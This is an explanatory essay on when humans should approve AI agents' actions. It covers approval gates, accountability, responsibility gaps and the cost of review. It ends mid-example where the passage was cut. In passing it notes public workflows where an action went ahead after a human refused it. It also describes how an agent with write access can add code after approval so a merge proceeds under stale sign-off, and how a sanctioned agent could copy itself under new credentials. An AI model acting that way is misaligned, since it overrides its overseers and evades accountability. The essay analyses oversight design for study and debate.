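# Why, and when, a human should approve what an AI agent does

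## What it means for a human to approve an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions with tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The tools are ordinary software, such as programs that run code, send email or write to a database. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal. Agents now write code, change live computer systems and send messages in their principals' names. Many organisations make them stop before some of these actions and wait until a person with authority allows the next step. This stopping point is called an approval gate. Allowing the action is called sign-off, and the person who gives or refuses it is the approver.

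Sign-off takes time, and approvers can be careless or badly informed, so requiring human approval needs a justification. Defenders of the requirement argue that someone should answer for the outcome, that a human may catch a harmful mistake, that lives may be at stake, that the decision may belong to a particular person, and that the people it affects may deserve a human's judgement. Whether any of these arguments succeeds depends partly on what the approver is approving, and when.

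### How an agent's change reaches a live system

Suppose a company's invoicing program rounds a tax figure wrongly. A developer describes the fault and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent reads the code, drafts a plan and carries it out through tool calls. Each call is a request to run one tool with particular inputs, such as a request to open a file, replace certain lines or run the tests. On GitHub, a service where developers store code and work on it together, the agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge the changed lines into the main copy of the program. Usually a person then reads the changes, asks for corrections and merges them. *GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent*, an independent guide, describes this process for GitHub's own agent. Customers' invoices stay wrong until release, when the company puts the new version on the machines that do the live work.

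A person's approval can be required at several points in an agent's work. When GitHub's agent proposes a change, the project's automated jobs do not run by default until a person clicks a button to allow them, because, GitHub warns, those jobs may have access to secrets such as passwords. Approval can also be required later, before a release. On GitHub, an organisation can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers for a live system, and only one of them has to approve. That person clicks "Approve and deploy" and can add an optional comment.

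Some agents skip all of this. For example, an agent that has the password to a live database can change the data with a single tool call, so the only point left to require human approval is the call itself.

The position of the gate limits what the approver can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of such agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one tool call. The developer above might approve "correct the tax rounding" and never learn that the agent also recalculated last year's invoices. If the agent asks after it has done something irreversible, the survey counts the exchange as notification rather than control.

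Reversibility means whether someone can undo an action's effects, and how quickly and easily. A clerk can edit a draft record in seconds, whereas undoing a submitted filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) strictly separates reversibility from approval. Reversibility depends on what the tool does and how difficult a rollback is in practice, regardless of who authorised the action, while the system's design determines whether the action needs approval.

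Designers nonetheless tend to tie the two together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines approval gates as explicit human confirmation before irreversible actions. It says an agent should turn to a human when its estimated chance of success falls below a set threshold, when the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or when the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Practice is roughly similar. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of the automated loops in which developers run coding agents and found human approval in 36% of them, mostly for actions that destroy something, affect a live system, spend money or reach outsiders.

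*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the traffic of the company's business customers and developers. Nearly half were in software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

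Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude did the classifying and, in manual checks, sometimes recorded a human where there was none. However, Anthropic also could not see any review that customers carry out later on their own systems. Being involved "in some way" is also much looser than sign-off. The sample counts calls rather than deployments, so long coding jobs with hundreds of small edits weigh heavily in it. Even so, 0.8% of a million calls is about 8,000. The volume has grown since then. Later in 2026, Anthropic wrote that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

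### Approving, watching, reviewing, setting rules

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal criterion. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that human's contribution. A human is *on* the loop if the process runs by default and the human can step in to prevent or change the result. The paper compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

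The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto is clear when the person is away. An agent that needs approval waits, while one that only gives the person a few minutes to veto acts if no veto comes. A well-known scale of automation puts these two arrangements on adjacent levels, even though a command to delete a database would run in the person's absence only under the second.

Watching live with the power to stop the agent is one form of being on the loop. Reviewing afterwards gives less control over any single action, because the reviewer reads the logs after the action and can change only what the agent does next. Advance rules are the limits, permissions and stopping conditions that a principal sets before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a distinct kind of human involvement, in which the principal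 sets the bounds on what the agent may do, inspects what happened and revises the rules for the next round. Advance rules can also create gates, for example by forbidding payments above a certain sum without confirmation.

A system may require human approval at a fixed step every time, or the agent may stop and ask for approval when it is unsure. The second approach requires less of the human and more of the agent, which has to recognise when to stop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists this as an open problem, because it may be hard for an agent to tell reliably which actions are consequential.

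"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" sorts agents into five levels of increasing autonomy, each defined by the role that remains for the user. An operator drives the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant gives directions and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The approver is at the fourth level because somebody whose only job is to approve has already handed over the plan and most of the choices in it.

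Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy in this sense is a design decision, separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. They also acknowledge that, at the top of the scale, an agent that needs only one easy approval to go out and earn its own revenue has risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

Experienced users more often choose to let an agent act without approving each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, interprets this as a shift from approving each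 action to actively monitoring the agent, and advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action. That interpretation is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Some users may also switch to automatic approval because of approval fatigue, the decline in an approver's attention as requests repeat.

### What one click does

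A reviewer who clicks "Approve and deploy" may be giving permission, checking for errors and putting their name on record at the same time. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, combines all three in its approval request. The request interrupts a risky action so that a person can confirm that it fits the principal's intent, risk appetite and business situation. It also logs who confirmed what, the scope of the confirmation and the policy version it was made under.

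An approval can give permission, check the action or create a record without doing the other two. Giving permission requires authority but may require no expertise. A finance director, for example, can allow a change to the billing system without being able to read any of it. Checking requires knowledge and time, and a contractor with no authority may be the best person to do it. A record needs only a true identity and a working log, so the entry can look the same whether the reviewer spent an afternoon on the change or never looked at it. Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes, but that someone who clicks without judgement is not overseeing anything by doing so.

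*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the duty to prevent unintended harm to aviation, and the duty to authorise consequential actions to debates over autonomous weapons. With agents, both duties usually fall on the user, who also wants the job finished. In mid-2025, where a project required approvals, GitHub did not let the person who had assigned a task to its agent approve the resulting change. That rule makes sense if approval is a check that someone else should carry out, but not if it is only permission, which the assigner was presumably happy to give.

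All of this assumes that the human's decision determines whether the action happens. But *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found public workflows in which the action went ahead after a refusal.

### Results, and the substitution question

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they include a human in an automated decision. Some concern results, such as correcting errors or taking over when the system breaks down. Others include giving reasons to the person affected, protecting that person's dignity, bearing liability, and preserving a job. They observe that a regulator may want a human involved regardless of performance, or even if it makes performance worse.

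Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud is a simple example of the argument that human review improves results. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the system's findings were wrong when it ran alone, and 44% were wrong when a human reviewed them. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a dreadful error rate, but if human review caused even part of the drop, that reduction in errors is the reason to have it.

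Anyone who values human approval for its results has to accept that results could count against it. In the talk abstract *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight because people are bad at it. They mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI's advice least where it would help them most. Himmelreich proposes that they commit in advance to deferring to the AI. The evidence concerns systems that advise a human decision-maker, and may not apply to agents that wait for approval.

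Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that when a judge passes a life sentence or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, the person concerned is owed a human who understands what is at stake and takes on the decision. In Susienka's view, something is missing without that human even if human experts agree that the AI decided correctly, so a better AI would not resolve the problem. The claim is limited to high-stakes decisions within relationships that already carry duties, like those of doctors to patients.

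The substitution question separates the two kinds of ground quite sharply. Suppose engineers built a machine check that stopped every harmful action a human approver would stop, and let through everything the human would let through, at no greater cost. Would it serve the purpose equally well? Anyone who argues for a human approver has to answer this. If the answer is yes, the argument supports a good check but gives no reason to prefer a person. If the answer is no, the argument's defender has to explain what the person adds.

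Engineers are already building such checks. Anthropic describes a classifier that replaces the human approver by examining each of an agent's actions before it runs. A fast filter first decides whether to block the action, and a slower reasoning stage reviews only the actions the filter flags. Whether this classifier is as reliable as a careful human is a separate question, and that standard is demanding. A checker that matches humans on average may fail on different cases, and one built on the same kind of model as the agent may well share its blind spots. So a ground for human approval that fails the substitution question in principle can still justify a human approver until an adequate machine check exists.

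### Five changes

Consider five changes that an agent might have ready, with only a sign-off between each of them and the live system.

- (A) The agent rewords a page of a company's internal help site. Anyone on the staff can restore the old text.
- (B) The agent deletes a live billing database and rebuilds it. If the backup turns out to be missing or stale, the record of who has paid and who owes what is gone.
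- (C) The agent alters the routing that determines which ambulance a dispatch centre sends to which call. Staff can put the old routing back in five minutes.
- (D) The agent widens its own access rights, so that it can write to systems it could previously only read. An administrator can withdraw the rights again.
- (E) The agent changes the rule by which a lender's software determines who qualifies for a loan. The edit may be one line long, and it applies to every applicant from then on.

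C is close to A when the actions are ranked by how hard it is to restore the software, but at the opposite end when they are ranked by what could happen to a patient during the five minutes. D harms nobody by itself, so it looks minor if only damage counts, but it changes the limits within which the principal agreed to let the agent act, which matters to anyone asking who had the authority to do that.

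E might make the lender's decisions more accurate, but that would not settle who chose the new rule or what the refused applicants are owed. EU data-protection law restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing. Baum and Laux note that in the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. But a human who signs off on E approves a rule, and may never see a single applicant.

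A count of irreversible actions like Anthropic's would probably include B but not the other four. The 0.8% therefore doesn't measure how often approval matters unless irreversibility is what makes it matter.

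## Approval so that a person answers for the outcome

Suppose the agent's new ambulance routing (change C) sends a crew the long way round, and a patient dies before staff restore the old version. The family will want someone to tell them why the routing changed. If a named person signed off on the change, there is at least somebody to ask. As an argument for requiring approval, the thought goes roughly like this:

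1. When an action can do serious harm, a person should answer for it.
2. An AI agent cannot answer for what it does.
3. If no person approves the agent's action, perhaps no person answers for it.
4. So a person should approve an agent's serious actions before it takes them.

The conclusion also requires two assumptions that are not obvious: that approving an action makes the approver answerable for it, and that no easier arrangement would make a person answerable.

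### Explaining, taking blame and paying

People use "answer for" in at least three senses. A person is *answerable* for an outcome if others can rightly ask them to explain and justify it, even if they weren't at fault. The head of the dispatch centre may owe the family an explanation after doing everything right. A person is *to blame* only if they did something wrong and, usually, could have known better and acted differently. A person or company is *legally liable* if the law can make them pay or face some other penalty, and a company can be liable even if nobody in it did anything blameworthy.

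Accountability is a relationship between people. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it as one in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use this definition for public officials, but it also fits a company, where the forum might be a board, a regulator or a court. By this standard, a name in an approval log doesn't make anyone accountable if nobody reads the log or questions the person named, because then there is no forum.

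### The responsibility gap

The third premise derives from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the idea that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control. Control requires that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. This works well enough for an ordinary machine, because the operating manual lists what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts the consequences, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.

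A machine that keeps learning after delivery breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts itself to traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and someone loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to fairly take responsibility for them, and calls this the responsibility gap.

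Matthias considered human approval as a remedy and dismissed it in a footnote. The example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the program. This objection is weaker for coding agents. The companies that use them mostly employ people who can read code, and they want the agents for their speed. But a thorough review of every change would use up much of the time the agent had saved.

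Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the same worry to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. Sparrow asks whom to try for the crime and rules out each candidate:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they could predict or control its choices.
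- The commanding officer sent it into action but did not pick the target. Holding the officer responsible treats a supposedly smart weapon like a stray artillery shell.
- The machine itself is no candidate, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because this is the minimum respect owed to the enemy, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. This differs from the conclusion in step 4. Sparrow grants that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but expects armies to drop this approval because combat is becoming too fast for people and the enemy can jam the link to the operator. Companies don't face enemy jamming, but competition also gives them reasons to remove whatever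 slows their agents down.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the responsibility gap is four problems, some of them much older than AI, since large bureaucracies also produce harms that no individual could foresee. A gap in *culpability* opens when, say, an automated car crashes in a way that nobody involved could have predicted. A gap in *moral accountability* opens when people cannot explain their own decisions, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the diagnostic software reached its result. A gap in *public accountability* opens when a government agency's real decisions move to programmers and contractors whom citizens cannot question. The last gap is in *active responsibility*, the duty to prevent harm, which people may not recognise as theirs or may be unable to fulfil.

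An approval gate should help most with active responsibility, because one person knows in advance that stopping a bad change is their job. It helps much less with the two gaps in explanation, because an approver who cannot understand why the agent changed the routing is in the same position as the doctor.

### Must a person answer, and could a machine?

The first premise is too strong if answering means taking blame. In a reply to Sparrow that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk to each person as low as the technology allows. The same could hold for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci respond that this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI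 systems. That seems right, and the bridge example supports a weaker form of the first premise. After a collapse, engineers still have to answer for it by appearing before an inquiry and showing what precautions they took, which is part of why it is acceptable for nobody to be to blame.

Danaher (2022) goes further, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and making the choice weighs heavily on people. An example is a dispatcher with one ambulance and two dying patients. Handing the choice to a machine could relieve the dispatcher, but only if everyone accepts that no human is then responsible. The argument is for sparing people guilt over decisions with no right answer, so it hardly applies to a deleted billing database. Even in the dispatcher's case, someone should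 be able to explain how the machine chooses.

The second premise has critics too. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose that the law could treat some AI agents as persons for limited purposes, without deciding whether they are conscious. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. The law could similarly require an agent to hold registered capital or insurance that a court could seize.

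Such a fund might compensate victims, but it cannot give a bereaved family an explanation. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent facing sanctions could copy itself and start again under new credentials. Their hardest cases are agents whose owner has died or is hiding behind shell companies. A dispatch centre's coding agent has an owner who can be found, so this argument can keep the second premise.

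### Who answers when nobody approved

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew and then claimed the reduction, but the airline refused it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

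The airline was held liable even though no employee had approved the chatbot's statement. The ruling comes from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts. It also concerns a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that took an action. Still, it is hard to see why a company should escape liability by giving its software more power. The third premise therefore seems false if "answers for it" means "has to pay". However, the ruling contains no explanation of why the chatbot got the policy wrong, nor the name of anyone at the airline who could give one.

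Several philosophers think that people also remain morally responsible. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of entity. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by placing responsibility for autonomous weapons within the military chain of command.

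*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) gives a more detailed account, based on delegation. In one of its cases, a lifting robot in a well-run care home wrenches a resident's shoulders after he states his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. Nobody foresaw this or could have stopped it. Porter nevertheless attributes the harm to the people who delegated the task to the robot, both those at the home and those who designed, constrained and approved the robot for that use. They are also to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose did not justify the risk.

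On this view, the missing approval leaves no gap in responsibility, because whoever gave the agent the password to the live system already answers for what it does there. Porter reaches this conclusion by dropping Matthias's requirement of knowledge and control at the time of the harm. Anyone who keeps that requirement will reject the conclusion, but Porter's answer is more natural if the question is only who owes an explanation. Someone who lends out a dangerous dog owes an explanation when it bites, even if the bite was a surprise.

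People might also close a responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), rejects the idea that people can take on blame and punishment this way, but argues that they can make themselves *answerable* by saying so, much as they can give consent. In Kiener's view, they can do this even after the harm has happened.

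If Kiener is right, a sign-off could be an act of this kind, as long as the approver understands that clicking the button means agreeing to answer for the action. But a head of engineering could do the same for everything the agent does in a year by signing one statement, so approval is not the only way to make someone answerable.

The third premise holds only in a narrower form. Without approvals, someone can usually answer for the general decision to use the agent, but perhaps nobody can answer for the particular action. For example, the head of the dispatch centre can tell the family why the centre lets an agent edit its routing, but only someone who looked at the change can explain why it seemed safe that afternoon.

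### What an approver has to know and control

Matthias's two conditions help test whether an approver can give that second kind of answer. The approver needs to know what the action is and what it could break, and needs the power to refuse. For the billing database (B), the approver should know at least that a recent backup exists and that someone has restored data from it successfully. An approver with two minutes, forty other requests and a manager who complains about every delay is formally allowed to refuse but can't realistically do so.

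An approver who relies on the agent for the facts may not be responsible for the outcome, even with plenty of time to decide. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose screen marks aircraft as friend or foe, based on an AI system's interpretation of radar data. If the system marks a friendly aircraft as hostile and the pilot fires, the pilot made the final decision, but Sparrow doubts whether the pilot is responsible for the result. The same doubt applies when an agent reports that the backup is fine and the approver has no independent way to check.

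An approver can be held answerable for the decision to approve or for the outcome. Anyone who clicks "approve" can fairly be asked why. An approver who had no time to look can say so, but that doesn't explain why, for example, a database was deleted. Answering for the outcome takes more knowledge and control than answering for the click, and a company that provides neither cannot expect approvers to answer for the outcome.

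The approver may also be a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system, and the people behind it, at the operator's expense. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors and paid less attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them at a difficult moment.

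Adding an approver can therefore make accountability worse. Before approval was required, the family would have questioned the people who bought the agent and gave it access. Now the inquiry can stop at the junior dispatcher who clicked the button.

### When several people approve

Organisations often ask for more than one approval, but this may not produce more accountability. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give a formal account of why. They count a person as responsible for a bad outcome if that person could have taken an action that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if nobody had such an action, while responsibility is diffuse if several people did, and each can then blame the others.

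In one of their examples, two factories sit on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. The same applies to a rule that requires two approvals. Either approver could have stopped a harmful change, so both are responsible if it goes live. This is true even if they decide one after the other, since each could still have refused. In practice, the first approver may expect the second to check the change properly, while the second assumes that the first already has.

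The result is quite different if one approval is enough and a refusal leaves the request open to others. A companion paper, Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, works through the equivalent case, in which either factory has enough poison to kill the fish by itself. Applied to two approvers, A and B, the definition gives these results when a harmful change goes live:

| Rule | What happened | Who could have guaranteed prevention |
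|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Both approved | A and B |
| Either may approve, deciding at the same time | At least one approved | Nobody |
| Either may approve, A first, and B knows A's decision | A refused, B approved | B |
| Either may approve, A first, and B knows A's decision | A approved | Nobody |

In the last row, A let the harmful change through but is not responsible under the definition, because B might have approved it anyway. Most people would call that a poor excuse, which suggests that the definition captures only one part of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov recognise another notion, under which people are responsible for what their own action ensures, and A is plainly responsible in that sense.

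Their more useful idea is second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is accountable. If a conference never assigns a reviewer to a paper, the chair is responsible for the missing review. Likewise, if a change goes live through a rule that leaves no one clearly in charge of it, whoever wrote the rule should answer for that. Such gaps may be hard to spot in advance in large procedures. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a sequential procedure for them belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution. With two or three approvers, though, a table like the one above is enough.

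### Where the record of responsibility is

In *Where Accountability Lives* (August 2026, revised in September), Farrag and Saber examined what an inquiry could learn from the records of a failed change. They archived 121 items, some of them duplicates: the documentation of four coding agents (GitHub's agent, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code), GitHub's pages on its own controls, and eighteen terms of service and other policy documents from seven companies. They divided the work into nine events, from assigning the task to releasing the change. For each event, they recorded who may act, who acts and under whose name, who has to check and whether the software enforces the check, and what record remains. They used the terms to identify who bears the consequences. A second person classified the checking mechanisms without seeing the first results and agreed on 23 of 25 decisions.

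Most of the terms make the user responsible for the agent's output. GitHub's terms for individual users, for example, require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber also searched three documents that apply to GitHub's large business customers, and these contain no such duty. The terms treat "output" as a single category, and none of the eighteen documents refers to a review, an approval or a merge as a step in the work. The "user" is normally an organisation, so the terms do not settle which person in it is responsible.

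Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation, at any of the nine events, that would show someone had carried out the check the terms require. For example, GitHub's audit log records that a person submitted a review but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it, and GitHub keeps the entry for 180 days. GitHub's pull request pages also display approvals, so Farrag and Saber go too far when they conclude that seven months after a merge nobody could establish from the published record who had endorsed the change. But neither the log nor the pull request page shows whether the approver read the change.

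Of the eighteen checking mechanisms in the study, fifteen hold up the work until the check happens. Customers can switch thirteen of those fifteen on or off, or can get permission to bypass them. These choices can affect what an approver controls. For example, a project can let GitHub merge a change automatically once it has the required approvals. Unless the project has also turned on the setting that cancels old approvals when the code changes, an agent with write access can add more code after a person approves, and the merge goes ahead under that person's approval. Farrag and Saber connect their findings to Elish's crumple zone, and point out that the nearest human has little control here because of how the system is configured, not because of a lack of attention or skill.

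The study covers what companies publish, which may differ from what their products and customers do. Later readers of the same pages overturned five of its eight original claims that something was missing, so its negative findings deserve some caution. Evidence from actual projects is consistent with its findings, however. Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of the merged ones, 5.5% showed no visible trace of human interaction, though someone may have read them carefully without leaving a trace. Of the rejected ones, 33.1% had no discernible reason for the rejection.

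A log could at least separate approvals from comments, and a company could require approvers to write down what they checked. Farrag and Saber mention the objection that compulsory records document compliance rather than judgement, and people will certainly paste "looks good" into the record. But if an approver falsely writes that they tested the backup, an inquiry can question them about that specific claim, which it couldn't do if they had only clicked a button.

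### Would a machine check do?

If the purpose of approval is to have a person answer for the outcome, a machine check cannot replace a human approver. Even if the check stopped every change that a careful approver would stop, the family would have nobody to question when a bad one got through. But the person who answers for the outcome does not have to be the one who approves the changes.

Cursor already sells something close to the substitute. Its agent can approve a pull request by itself if it rates the risk below a threshold the customer has set, and Cursor's terms leave the customer responsible for evaluating the result. GitHub announced a similar option, off by default, for its review agent on 1 September 2026. A head of operations who chose the threshold, can explain the choice to the board and could lose their job over it would be accountable in Bovens's sense without having approved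 any of the changes.

An approver can also answer for the particular case. After the loss of the billing database, an approver might say, "I restored a copy from the backup at noon, and it worked." The head of operations can say only that the company lets the agent delete databases when an automatic backup check passes. That answer may be good, and it may rest on weeks of thought, while the approver had ten minutes. Waiting for an approver is worthwhile when the case has features the company did not anticipate when it set the rule, and the approver can investigate them.

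## Approval to prevent harm, above all harm that cannot be undone

An approver who restores a copy of the billing database from backup before letting the agent delete the original (change B) can explain the decision if anyone asks later. The test can also prevent the loss, because if it shows that the backup is empty, the approver refuses and the database survives. The approver is then acting as a safety check, which a company can judge, like a smoke alarm, by what it prevents and what it costs.

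### When a check earns its cost

Suppose a company is deciding whether a certain kind of action should wait for approval. Six quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the action is harmful
- *H*, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- *d*, the chance that the approver blocks a harmful action
- *c*, the cost of the review, including the delay
- *B*, the benefit of a good action
- *f*, the chance that the approver blocks a good action by mistake

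Without approval, the action is worth (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H* on average. With approval, the company gets the benefit of the good actions that the approver lets through, suffers the harmful ones that the approver misses, and pays for the review. That comes to (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* − *c*. The second amount is larger than the first when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

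The left side is the harm the approver prevents on average. The right side is the cost of the review plus the benefits lost to mistaken refusals.

Suppose an agent changes a live database, and one change in a thousand would destroy records worth $2,000,000. A review costs $50, a good change is worth $500, and the approver wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. Without approval, the expected loss is $2,000 per change. The right side of the rule, which is the cost of approval, is about $60. Approval is therefore worthwhile if the approver blocks more than about 3% of harmful changes, which even an inattentive person might manage. If the company can roll back most of the damage, so that *H* is only $200,000, the approver has to block more than about 30%. If *H* is below about $60,000, even a perfect approver costs more than they save.

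However, the rule compares only two options, and the company could also forbid the agent to make such changes. In the $2,000,000 case, averaged over all changes, the good ones bring in about $500 and the harmful ones cost $2,000, so an unsupervised agent loses the company about $1,500 per change. An approver who blocks 3% of the harmful changes barely reduces that loss. Allowing the changes is better than forbidding them only if the approver blocks more than about 78% of the harmful ones. The table shows the average value of a change, counting a forbidden change as zero.

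| Loss from a harmful change | No approval | Approver blocks 30% | Approver blocks 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000,000 | −$1,500 | −$960 | +$240 |
| $200,000 (with rollback) | +$300 | +$300 | +$420 |

Rollback alone raises the value of a change from −$1,500 to +$300, which is more than most approvers could do here. An approver without rollback would have to block 93% of harmful changes to do as well, and experiments would have to measure how often real approvers block them. The backup system costs money too, but a company that can afford only one safeguard should probably start with a backup that works. Safin and Balta recommend a similar safeguard called write staging. For example, the agent writes a pending note that a caseworker can amend, instead of writing straight to the official record.

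### How many actions to check

The rule treats each action separately, but an agent's mistakes can build on each other. If it misreads a customer's account in one step, the next ten steps may all be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simple model in which the expected harm per unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If errors did not spread, it would be best to review everything when the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and nothing otherwise. When errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even though each review costs more than the harm it directly prevents. In the book's worked cases, a company should review about a fifth of actions when that harm is around a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when it is 80% of the cost.

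The book presents this as a conceptual model whose parameters anyone can change. The model assumes that a reviewed action does no harm (*d* = 1).

That assumption is generous, and becomes more so as requests pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models approval fatigue, and in its model the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions. The result doesn't come from studies of people, but arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day, of which 10 are risky, with a 1% chance of harm each, and 190 are routine, with a 0.02% chance each. An approver who sees only the risky ones and blocks 60% of the harmful changes stops one about every 17 days. If the same person sees all 200 and blocks only 20% of the harmful changes, they stop one about every 36 days. So each extra request lowers *d* for all the others, an effect that *c* doesn't include.

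This is a reason to doubt blanket rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts sending an email among the irreversible actions that always warrant approval. But if one routine email in a thousand causes $500 of embarrassment, the expected loss is 50 cents per email, which is less than it costs to have someone on an ordinary salary read and consider it. The guide's other criteria fit this comparison better. It recommends more scrutiny for actions that affect outsiders, where *H* is likely to be larger, and for actions new to the agent in that setting, where nobody has a good estimate of *p*.

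*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes in a long task. It recommends matching oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A good record is evidence that the rule's *p* is low, but for rare and expensive failures the record has to be very long. If each harmful change costs $2,000,000 and the approver blocks 30% of such changes, approval is better than no approval unless *p* is below about 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is that low, the agent would have to make about 30,000 similar changes, none of them harmful. It might well have to start again after an update to its model.

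### Why irreversible actions deserve a pause

Economists noticed in the 1970s that irreversibility matters beyond making a loss bigger, so *H* doesn't fully cover it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a redwood forest or open it to loggers when nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, explains their argument that an irreversible decision destroys options, so its expected benefits should be marked down. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would have cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

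Suppose an agent proposes to delete an archive of old customer files to save $1,000 in storage. There is a 1% chance that someone still needs the files, in which case deleting them would cost the company $50,000.

- Deleting the files now is worth 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $50,000 = $490 on average.
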